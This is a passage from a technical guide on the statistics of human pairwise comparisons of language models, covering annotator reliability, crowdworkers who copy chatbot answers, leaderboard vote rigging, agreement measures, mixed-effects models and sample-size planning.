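Statistical models can have the same problem. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates an honesty parameter η for each annotator:

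P(annotator says B is better) = η × b/(a + b) + (1 − η) × a/(a + b)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the shared strengths, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 reverses the shared strengths. This model suits a task with spammers, but if most people prefer B, someone who sincerely prefers A gets a low η and looks dishonest.

Whatever checks the developer uses, it should write the rules for excluding annotators before looking at the results, and report the results with and without the excluded annotators.

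### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator can paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. Most evidence on this behaviour comes from surveys and writing tasks. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they probably hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so a check for poor work could easily have missed them.

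Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by language models. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Software agents that complete a whole study without a person seem to be rarer. The ten-platform comparison found them in 11–16% of responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere, and those it found looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots than language models. The comparison used Prolific's own detection tool, which in a trial correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the political scientist Sean Westwood told Retraction Watch that outside researchers can't verify this result because Prolific hasn't given them access.

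AI use is harder to detect in annotators' clicks than in their written answers. Prolific's test for AI-written answers works only on free text, and it can unfairly flag people whose task requires them to consult outside sources, as the accuracy question does. Attention checks also help little, because AI passes about 99.8% of them, according to Prolific's guidance. The same guidance cites a study in which disabling copy and paste and showing the text as an image together nearly halved the use of language models. In a preference test, these measures would also make it harder for honest annotators to look up a claim.

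*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the annotators' clicks. The developer first has a language model judge the same pairs. Suppose it picks B on 100 of them. Annotators who read the responses will sometimes disagree with the model, and they will tend to do so on the same pairs. Within these 100 pairs, the method measures how often an annotator's answer matches a colleague's on the same pair, then subtracts how often it matches the colleague's answer on a different pair. For someone who copies the model or clicks at random, the two rates are about equal, so the score is near zero.

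The researchers tested this method on MultiPref by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats, including up to 20% who copied GPT-4. The method scored a randomly chosen real annotator above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four other methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the other methods fell to 45% or below, so they tended to score cheats above real annotators. This can happen because cheats who copy the same model agree with each other.

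The method works best if the developer guesses which model the cheats are using, and it can miss people who combine the model's answer with their own. Even with about 180 pairs per annotator in MultiPref, compared with 30 in the worked example, some real annotators scored below the average cheat. A low score is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but not enough to refuse payment. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers, 38.6% had rejected submissions, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn against penalising workers on unreliable evidence.

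If two of the 20 annotators copied their answers from a model that picked B 45 times and A 15 times, they would account for 30 of B's 60-judgement lead. For an important decision, the developer could have some annotators work under supervision. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates supervised or identity-checked settings as lower risk, and notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people determined to cheat.

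### Careless and hostile votes on a public site

Public sites can't choose their voters. In 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal took 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and replaced some with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose five places, another fell five, and the third didn't move. When 10% of votes instead came from someone promoting one of the three, that model rose by at least four places.

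These models were in the middle of a crowded ranking and had relatively few votes. Random votes do less harm in a two-model test. If 10% of the decisive judgements in the worked example were random, B's expected share would fall only from 56.25% to 55.6%. Hostile judgements do much more harm. Changing 31 judgements from B to A, barely more than one annotator's workload, would put A ahead by 241 to 239.

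*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows how close some rankings are, even without cheating. Removing nine of 49,938 votes changed the top of a Chatbot Arena ranking, while MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so removing nine at random would rarely have this effect.

Later work confirmed that manipulation was possible and led to new defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found in a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that manipulation would take roughly a thousand votes on a site with no defences. They worked with Chatbot Arena's developers,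 who already limited voting speed and looked for malicious users, and were adding logins and more bot checks.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy from April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations. A new model's first score may still be based on only a few thousand votes, and a thousand hostile votes matter far more in a sample that small than among tens of millions.

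### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It can be misleading when one answer is very common, for example when two annotators judge the same 100 pairs for accuracy and call most of them ties.

| | Second: B | Second: A | Second: tie | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| First: A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
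| First: tie | 4 | 4 | 82 | 90 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 84 pairs, or 84%. But two people who each called ties 90% of the time at random would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.90² = 0.815, so κ = (0.84 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.14. If each annotator had used the three answers equally often, chance agreement would be one-third, and the same 84% agreement would give a κ of 0.76.

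The low kappa comes from disagreement about which pairs contain a difference worth reporting, since these annotators never name opposite winners. Of the 18 pairs on which at least one of them named a winner, they agreed on only two. The two blocking programs that Kraus and Kroll compared are a real example of the same effect. The programs gave the same result on 87% of questions, mostly because both let nearly everything through, and their kappa was 0.09.

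Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. In the worked example, a different three of the 20 annotators judge each pair, so Kraus and Kroll's advice would be to use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for missing judgements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Based on the trial's totals, two randomly chosen answers would differ about 63.5% of the time on the overall question and 55.5% on accuracy. If annotators who judged the same pair disagreed half the time on each question, alpha would be about 0.21 overall and 0.10 for accuracy. With alpha, a disagreement between A and a tie can also count less than one between A and B.

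The developer should record which model each annotator chose, not which side of the screen. Broukhim and colleagues got an agreement score (alpha) of only 0.03 for written responses when they coded choices by presentation order, because annotators who preferred the same response but saw the pair in opposite orders were counted as disagreeing.

Average judgments can be useful even when individual annotators often disagree. In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people compare slides made by ten AI configurations. The annotators agreed only 59% of the time, yet the overall ranking closely matched the scores from a model judge, with a correlation of 0.958. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings of written responses had a reliability of 0.24 for one person and 0.74 for the average of about nine people.

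### Finding out why annotators disagree

Low agreement can mean that the instructions are unclear, the responses are too similar to separate, or the annotators have different preferences. Asking the same annotators to judge some pairs again helps to distinguish these causes. If they repeat their own answers much more often than they match other people's, the differences between them are stable. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict others, different preferences probably aren't the main cause.

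In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored some images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier scores, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. The higher correlation with their own scores suggests that the annotators differed from each other in lasting ways, but its shortfall from 1 shows how much each annotator's own judgements varied.

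In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were, and at first their ratings hardly agreed. When two of them rated 250 texts again, their new ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier ratings (0.58 and 0.42). This suggests that their standards had changed and become more alike, and that much of the original disagreement was not a lasting difference in taste.

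Annotators can also disagree consistently because they read a word in the instructions, such as "accuracy", in different ways. Asking them to explain their choices should reveal this.

In the worked example, each annotator could judge three of their 30 pairs again a week later, with the sides swapped. That gives 60 repeats, enough to estimate roughly how often annotators in the whole pool agree with their own earlier choices, but not enough to judge any one person. Suppose annotators agree with each other 50% of the time. If they agree with themselves 80% of the time, there are probably real differences between them. If they agree with themselves only 55% of the time, either the responses are very similar or the annotators are careless, and the pairs with known answers can help show which.

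## Separating annotator differences from model differences

In the worked example, B leads A by 60 judgements, but the judgements came from only 20 people, and another 20 might have preferred A. To work out how much of the lead is due to the models, the developer needs to know how annotators differ.

| Annotators differ in | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Which model they favour | One picks B on 18 of 30 pairs, another on 8 | The lead depends on whom the developer recruited |
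| How readily they call a tie | One never does, another does on a third of pairs | People who rarely call ties count for more if the developer drops ties |
| Which side they favour | One picks the left response 60% of the time | None on average, if B appears equally often on each side |
| How consistent they are | One repeats their own answers 90% of the time, another 60% | Careless answers pull B's share towards one half |

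### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their answers were ties or slight preferences. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each response for helpfulness. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, more than one of which could apply to a pair.

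| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, differently | 20% | 0% |
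| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, but a difference in length between two responses doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. Ordinary inconsistency can also cause a lot of disagreement. If four people share the same preference but each chooses against it one time in ten, they will disagree on 34% of pairs. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), cites a study of four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

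### Differences by age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE to compare groups of people, and recruited from 22 groups in the US and UK, each defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Someone who is Asian, under 35 and a Democrat belongs to three of these groups, so the raw results for each group would mix the effects of age, ethnicity and politics.

To separate them, the researchers used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which adds group adjustments to Davidson's model of ties. When a participant compares models A and B, A's advantage is

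d = (θ_A − θ_B) + (g_A − g_B)/√3

Each θ is a model's general skill. Each g is the sum of three adjustments to that skill, one each for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps their sum on the same scale as a single adjustment. Davidson's formulas then turn d into the chances of a win, a loss and a tie, where e^(2d) is the ratio of A's strength to B's.

The model also estimates how widely the adjustments vary within each category. The less the age groups differ, the more it pulls their adjustments towards zero. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It prevents a few unusual judgements in one group from producing a large adjustment.

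Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank among the 28 models, compared with 1.3 places for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Older people also called ties more often on the overall question, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

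Some of these shifts must be noise, because each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model, and many models were close together. But noise should affect the ethnicity and politics shifts about as much as the age shifts, so it probably doesn't explain why the age shifts were twice as large.

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, as Arena's voters do, so the age differences may partly reflect what people asked about. HUMAINE also can't show how much individuals differ within a group, because its 119,890 judgements cover five questions per comparison, or barely more than one comparison per participant on average. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring a person's judgements from their group, and cite work in which adding demographic information improved predictions very little. Researchers therefore still need to measure individual differences,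 even when they recruit a balanced mix of ages.

### Designing the test so that differences cancel

Some differences between annotators cancel out if the developer assigns the work carefully. Side preferences cancel out if each annotator sees each model's responses on the left equally often. If B were on the left in 20 of 30 pairs instead of 15, an annotator who always picks the left response would add 10 judgements to B's lead without comparing the responses.

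Each annotator should also judge a random selection of prompts. If one person judges all the coding prompts and prefers A, the developer can't tell whether A is better at coding or whether that person just likes A. Spreading the coding prompts across all 20 annotators lets the developer separate these explanations.

In a two-model test, every judgement compares both models, so a harsh annotator is harsh to both. With more models, the developer has to arrange for the same annotators to judge all of them. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a model trained on survey data reflected their country's values better than other models did. Each person judged 10 prompts drawn at random from 36, with the responses in random order. But the researchers recruited 104 people for one comparison and 72 for another, and only the first group included anyone from Japan. A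 difference between the two win rates could therefore come partly from differences between the groups. Having everyone judge some pairs from each comparison would have avoided this.

### A model with effects for annotators and prompts

After collecting the judgements, the developer can estimate B's advantage while allowing for differences between annotators and prompts. For decisive judgements, a suitable model is

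log-odds that annotator j picks B on prompt i = β + u_i + v_j + (α + s_j)x_ij

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | B's advantage for a typical annotator on a typical prompt |
| u_i | How much more prompt i favours B than a typical prompt does |
| v_j | How much more annotator j favours B than a typical annotator does |
| x_ij | +1 if B was on the left, −1 if it was on the right |
| α | The average preference for the left side |
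| s_j | How far annotator j's side preference differs from the average |

The terms u, v and s are random effects, with each set drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The model estimates the spread of each distribution and applies the same partial pooling as HUMAINE's model. The annotator and prompt effects are crossed because each annotator judges many prompts and several annotators judge each prompt. If every prompt had only one annotator, it would be much harder to distinguish an unusual prompt from an unusual judgement.

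*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much these terms can matter. Seven students of English and psychology each judged 60 pairs of short stories, with no tie option. Each pair had one story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The researchers fitted β + u_i + v_j separately for three model pairings and six questions.

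GPT-5, with its default reasoning setting, won 60% of 140 overall judgements against GPT-4o. If those judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would clearly be ahead. A model that included effects for annotators and pairs gave an interval of 43% to 78%, which includes 50%. Only five of the 18 combinations of pairing and question had intervals that excluded 50%.

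Most of the extra uncertainty came from the small number of readers. The annotator effects had a variance of 0.49, or a standard deviation of 0.7 on the log-odds scale. If a typical reader picks GPT-5 60% of the time, readers one standard deviation either side would pick it about 43% and 75% of the time. A sample of seven readers could easily include too many who pick GPT-5 more often than the typical reader, or too many who pick it less often.

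The researchers argue that their readers had different tastes and weren't careless. For six of the seven readers, at least one aspect, such as empathy or engagement, closely matched their overall choices, and different readers gave weight to different aspects. The match rules out random clicking, but a halo effect could also produce it within one person's answers.

All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs, which the researchers give as evidence that the readers could recognise a clear difference. This evidence is weak, because seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60. Showing the readers some pairs twice would have tested their consistency more directly.

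### Adding ties and individual thresholds

The logistic model leaves out ties, although annotators differ greatly in how often they call them. An ordinal model, which treats the three answers as ordered with a tie between A and B, can include them. One version is Rao and Kupper's model with a separate threshold t_j, zero or more, for each annotator. If η_ij stands for the whole right-hand side of the previous equation, then

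P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_j − η_ij))

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(t_j + η_ij))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

The annotators' thresholds can also be random effects, modeled on the log scale to keep them positive. The estimate for an annotator who judged only 30 pairs then draws partly on the other annotators' judgments.

Suppose two annotators both have η = 0.21, which is B's advantage in the worked example according to Rao and Kupper's model.

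| Threshold | B | A | Tie | B's share of decisive judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 42% | 5% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 23% | 46% | 58% |

The two annotators hold the same opinion of the two models, but one calls nine times as many ties as the other. If the analysis doesn't give each annotator a separate threshold for calling a tie, the developer might conclude that the annotator with more ties sees much less difference between the models.

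Modeling how consistently each annotator chooses requires another term. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked eight clinicians to rate possible answers to ambiguous psychiatric questions, converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons and gave each clinician a slope that multiplies the difference between two answers' strengths. A clinician with a steep slope follows these differences closely, while one with a slope near zero chooses almost at random. The researchers treat most variation between clinicians as legitimate, because some experts accept more answers than others.

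An annotator's slope is hard to estimate in a test of two models, because an annotator who picks B half the time could be answering at random or could firmly prefer B on some prompts and A on others. To tell which, the developer needs to check whether the annotator's choices tend to match other people's from prompt to prompt, or whether they stay the same when pairs are repeated.

### How shared annotators and prompts inflate the variance

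The developer can also estimate the extra uncertainty without fitting a full model. The developer scores each judgement 1 for B, 0 for a tie and −1 for A, so that the average is the net preference for B. The intraclass correlation ρ_annotator is the share of the variance in these scores that comes from differences between annotators, and ρ_prompt is the share that comes from differences between prompts.

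Suppose there are N judgements, each with variance σ². If they were independent, their average would have variance σ²/N. But two judgements of the same prompt by different people have a covariance of σ²ρ_prompt, and two judgements by the same person on different prompts have a covariance of σ²ρ_annotator. If k people judge each prompt and each person judges m prompts, every judgement shares its prompt with k − 1 others and its annotator with m − 1 others. Adding up all the variances and covariances and dividing by N² gives

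variance of the average = (σ²/N) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ_prompt + (m − 1)ρ_annotator]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. In the worked example, k = 3 and m = 30. If ρ_prompt = 0.10 and ρ_annotator = 0.05, the design effect is

1 + 2 × 0.10 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.65

The 600 judgements therefore carry about as much information as 226 independent ones. The overall net preference is a lead of 0.10, and its standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.059. Annotators add 1.45 to the design effect and prompts add only 0.20, because each judgement shares its annotator with 29 others and its prompt with only two. Prompts add less even though judgements that share a prompt are twice as correlated as judgements that share an annotator.

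An annotator correlation of 0.05 is a reasonable assumption but possibly a low one. Converting the annotator variances in the story study to the scale of the judgements gives roughly 0.05 for DeepSeek's two models and 0.10 to 0.11 for the two comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. At 0.10, the design effect in the worked example would be 4.1. The developer should estimate both correlations from its own pilot if it can, though a pilot with five people will give only a rough figure for annotators.

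The correlation also determines how far partial pooling pulls an annotator's estimate towards the average. Suppose an annotator picks B in 18 of 24 decisive judgements, or 75%, when the average across annotators is 56%. With a correlation of 0.05, the best estimate of that annotator's rate on new prompts is about 67%.

A high correlation for prompts means that people tend to agree about individual pairs, which is useful if the developer wants a verdict on each pair. In the story study, the correlation between different readers' judgements of empathy was 0.19, and the reliability of the seven-reader average was 0.62. For narrative complexity, the seven-reader reliability was only 0.12, so another seven readers might have given quite different verdicts on the same stories.

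### When to treat annotators as fixed

Random effects suit annotators who represent a larger population, such as the product's future users, while fixed effects are appropriate if the developer cares only about the people who took part. For example, if a law firm asks all six of its lawyers to compare two models because those six will use the winner, it doesn't need to account for the chance that other lawyers would choose differently.

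With fixed effects, each annotator has their own term in the model, and the result is the average for those particular people. Their leanings then add no uncertainty to that average, so the factor for the worked example falls from 2.65 to 0.95 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.15, and the standard error would be about 0.039 instead of 0.059.

This choice can reverse a conclusion. In the story study, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o overall in at least 99.9% of resamples that kept the same seven readers and varied only the story pairs. As a group, these readers almost certainly preferred GPT-5, but their judgements don't establish that most similar readers would.

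Three or four annotators are too few to estimate how widely annotators vary, so fixed effects may be the only practical choice in a very small test. The developer should then say that the result applies only to those people. Prompts can also be treated as fixed if, for example, a company's assistant only ever answers the same 50 questions and the test uses all 50.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

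Some methods go further and give less influence to annotators who seem unreliable. Crowd-BT does this by estimating each person's honesty. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume instead that a poor annotator guesses. With probability q an annotator follows the shared strengths, and otherwise they flip a coin:

P(annotator picks B) = q × b/(a + b) + (1 − q) × 1/2

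The method repeatedly estimates the chance that each judgement was real rather than a guess, then uses these chances as weights to update the strengths and each annotator's q. Suppose q = 0.8 and B has a 90% chance of winning. A vote for B has a weight of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88, and a vote for A has a weight of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44. The vote for A counts half as much because the method gives it a higher chance of being a guess. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of analysis.

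*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each annotator a slope and suggests warning or excluding those with a negative slope, since they tend to prefer models that others consider worse. Reversing every slope and every score would fit the data equally well, so the method assumes that most annotators answer responsibly. The tests used early Chatbot Arena votes from the 42 people who had voted at least 50 times. Adding the slopes improved predictions slightly, from 0.750 to 0.758 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers corrupted some people's votes, the method identified those people with an F1 score of about 0.90, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

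With all these methods, as with Crowd-BT, a sincere minority preference can look like dishonesty or guessing. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the underlying assumption explicit in *RE-PO*, a method for training models on unreliable judgements: every pair has one noise-free preference, and each annotator's answer either matches it or is corrupted. They applied the method to MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to taste.

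Suppose the annotators in the worked example are more sharply divided than a correlation of 0.05 implies, and each makes 24 decisive judgements. Thirteen of them pick B 17 times each, and the other seven pick A 17 times each. The totals are still 270 for B and 210 for A, so B's share is still 56%.

Crowd-BT can fit these numbers perfectly by treating the seven as dishonest and reversing their votes, which puts B's share at 71% or more. The coin-flip model would treat the seven as guessing, and excluding annotators with negative slopes would remove them, so either approach would also put B's share at 71% or more. Safeguards that discourage extreme estimates would make these results less extreme but wouldn't change their direction. The methods would make a modest majority look like a large one by discounting the annotators who disagreed.

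This objection is weaker when annotators compare many models. Someone with unusual tastes will usually agree that a very weak model is worse than a strong one, so their slope will be positive. The objection is also weaker for accuracy, where a right answer often exists, although a careful expert can still be outnumbered by people who missed an error. Xu and Jurgens's NUTMEG method is a compromise that estimates competence separately within each demographic group. This protects groups that disagree with the majority, but not individuals who disagree with their own group.

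In a test of two models, any weights should therefore come from the pairs with known answers, not from agreement with other annotators.

### When groups favour different models

Suppose 12 of the 20 annotators are under 35 and the other eight are over 55, and their overall judgements divide as follows.

| Age | B better | A better | Tie | All | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 190 | 100 | 70 | 360 | +0.25 |
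| Over 55 | 80 | 110 | 50 | 240 | −0.125 |
| Together | 270 | 210 | 120 | 600 | +0.10 |

The combined figure describes neither group well, so the developer should report each group's result with its standard error. Assuming the same intraclass correlations as before, the standard errors are about 0.07 for the younger group and 0.09 for the older one. The younger annotators' preference for B is fairly clear, but the older annotators' preference for A is less certain because a different eight people might have leaned towards B. The developer should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because trying enough ways of dividing 20 people will turn up one that seems to matter.

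A developer that needs a single number can weight each group's result by the group's share of the population. HUMAINE does this with US and UK census data, applying separate weights for age, ethnicity and politics. For a product, the weights should reflect its users. If 30% of the users in the worked example are under 35 and the rest are over 55, B's net preference is 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.70 × 0.125 ≈ −0.01, and its lead disappears. B is ahead only if more than a third of users are in the younger group. Publishing this threshold lets readers whose products have different users work out which model those users would prefer overall.

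A weighted average can still favour a model that one group strongly dislikes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers rules from voting theory that choose a mixture of models. A maximal lottery gives the models probabilities such that a model drawn at random from the mixture would win, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other model. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. With three models, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets one-third.

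A maximal lottery still depends on how many people from each group voted. The researchers therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in whichever group is worst served. They grouped LMArena votes by prompt language. The maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery split it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. For the five most disputed pairs of models, when two voters were drawn at random from different language groups, their groups had opposite preferences 42–47% of the time.

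Those five pairs are the most extreme of many, and two nearly equal models often swap ranks between groups by chance. Language also affects what people ask and how well a model can answer, so these differences don't necessarily reflect taste.

With two models and a single set of results, a maximal lottery picks the majority's choice, but a robust lottery can mix the two models. In the worked example, leaving out ties, it would choose B with a probability of 66% and A with a probability of 34%. If everyone got B, B would win 42% of the older group's comparisons with A. The mixture raises the lowest win rate for any group, against either model, to 45%. That improvement is small, and the mixture would give many people the model they like less. If the developer can afford to keep both models, it would do better to let users choose.

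## Deciding how many prompts, annotators and judgements to collect

The worked example used 20 annotators and 200 prompts, but nothing so far shows that these numbers were large enough. To choose them, the developer first has to decide the smallest difference the test should be able to detect.

### Power and the smallest difference worth detecting

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. "Detect" here means reaching statistical significance at the 5% level, so two equally good models would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. With 50% power, a test misses a difference of that size half the time, and a reader may mistake the miss for proof that the models are equal.

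Large differences are easier to detect than small ones, so the developer has to decide what size of difference to plan for. A sensible choice is the smallest one that would change the decision. For example, if replacing A would take a month of engineering work, the developer might not do it for a net preference below 0.10. The developer should base this threshold on the benefits and drawbacks of switching, and can set it before collecting any data.

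Language model researchers have long neglected to plan the size of their human evaluations. In 2020, Card and colleagues argued for taking statistical power seriously in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Lee cites the paper among earlier warnings that human evaluations are often too small to detect modest differences.

The calculation is short if the judgements are independent. Suppose the test collects n decisive judgements. If the models are equally good, B's share of them has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and the result is significant when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. If B's true share is 0.5 + δ, the observed share will fall more than 1.28 standard errors below that only 10% of the time. For 90% power, δ therefore has to equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

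δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n

n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

| δ | B's share of decisive judgements | Decisive judgements needed | All judgements, with 20% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 70% | 66 | about 80 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 263 | about 330 |
| 0.0625 | 56.25% | 673 | about 840 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1,052 | about 1,300 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 6,575 | about 8,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many judgements. For a net preference of 0.10 (δ = 0.0625 in the trial), accepting 80% power would reduce the total from about 840 judgements to about 630.

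The trial collected only 600 judgements. If they were independent, it would have had about a 78% chance of detecting a true net preference of 0.10. But they share annotators and prompts, and the design effect of 2.65 from the previous section lowers that chance to about 39%.

### How often the difference is small

In Lee's main analysis of Chatbot Arena, six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median pair among those six would need about 500 decisive judgements for 90% power. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that the models write, 27 of 66 pairs had margins that small. Some of those pairs had as few as ten judgements, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that close contests aren't rare even when people can run the code.

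Lee also compared Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed list of prompts, and concluded that selected prompts produce larger margins, but the evidence is mixed. The median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285 compared with 0.321), though the confidence intervals overlap widely, and three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. When Lee drew equal numbers of judgements from each pair, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but that comparison seems to include many Arena pairs that the comparison of medians left out.

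Lee's explanation is that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. However, almost every Arena prompt had only one judgement for a given pair of models, so the calculation also counted ordinary disagreement between people as differences between prompts.

A developer with a limited budget can try to increase power by collecting a few judgements on each type of prompt, then collecting the rest on the types where the models seem to differ most. Lee proves that when the differences are spread over many types, no scheme of this kind does much better in the worst case than giving each type its natural share. In a replay of existing Arena votes, the two-stage method didn't improve power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs.

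Even where this works, the result describes only the selected prompts, as it does with the method of Boubdir and colleagues.

### What a pilot can and can't estimate

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. The developer estimates δ from the pilot, then uses the formula to check whether the budget is large enough. If the estimate is about 0.05 or less, the full test will need around 1,000 judgements, and Lee suggests switching to a more selective set of prompts or reporting the comparison as underpowered. In Lee's example, B wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, so δ is 0.06 and the full test needs 731 judgements.

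The estimate of 731 judgements is very uncertain. The standard error of a share based on 50 judgements is 0.07, so the 95% interval for δ runs from about −0.08 to 0.20. The developer would need only 66 judgements if δ were 0.20, and no number would be enough if it were zero. Even if B's true share is 56.25%, A will come out ahead in about 15% of pilots of 50 judgements. A developer who continues only when the pilot looks promising will therefore abandon some good replacements. For some of the others, the pilot will overstate the difference by chance, and the developer will plan a test that is too small.

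It's safer to base δ on the smallest difference worth detecting and use the pilot for other things, such as estimating the tie rate. Suppose 20% of 50 pilot judgements are ties. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 31%, but the number of judgements required would only range from about 740 to 980. A small pilot measures the annotator correlation poorly, so the developer should take a figure from similar studies and also repeat the calculation with a higher one.

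### Why more judgements can't replace more annotators

The formula 2.63/δ² assumes that judgements are independent, and Lee found no sign that they weren't. But Lee checked only for correlation between judgements of the same prompt, and over 99.9% of the Arena prompts had just one judgement for a given pair. Lee didn't check for correlation between votes by the same person, which is the larger problem in a commissioned test.

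The variance formula from the previous section shows why if we rewrite it in terms of the number of judgements N, the number of prompts P and the number of annotators J:

variance of net preference = σ² × [(1 − ρ_prompt − ρ_annotator)/N + ρ_prompt/P + ρ_annotator/J]

In the trial, σ² is 0.79. Collecting more judgements reduces the first term, adding prompts reduces the second, and only recruiting more annotators reduces the third. With 20 annotators and an annotator correlation of 0.05, the third term alone gives a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.05/20) = 0.044. If the same 20 people judged a million prompts, the developer would know their average preference almost exactly, but still wouldn't know how well they represent everyone else.

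Detecting a net preference of 0.10 with 90% power requires a standard error of at most 0.10/3.24 = 0.031. With 20 annotators, power can't exceed about 61%, however many pairs they judge. The third term falls below the limit only with 42 annotators or more, and with exactly 42, each would have to judge an impractically large number of pairs. The table shows combinations that reach 90% power when every judgement is on a different prompt. The last column assumes that recruiting and training one annotator costs as much as ten judgements.

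| Annotators | Judgements each | Judgements in all | Total cost, in judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | about 1,600 | about 67,000 | about 67,000 |
| 50 | 93 | 4,650 | 5,150 |
| 60 | 43 | 2,580 | 3,180 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

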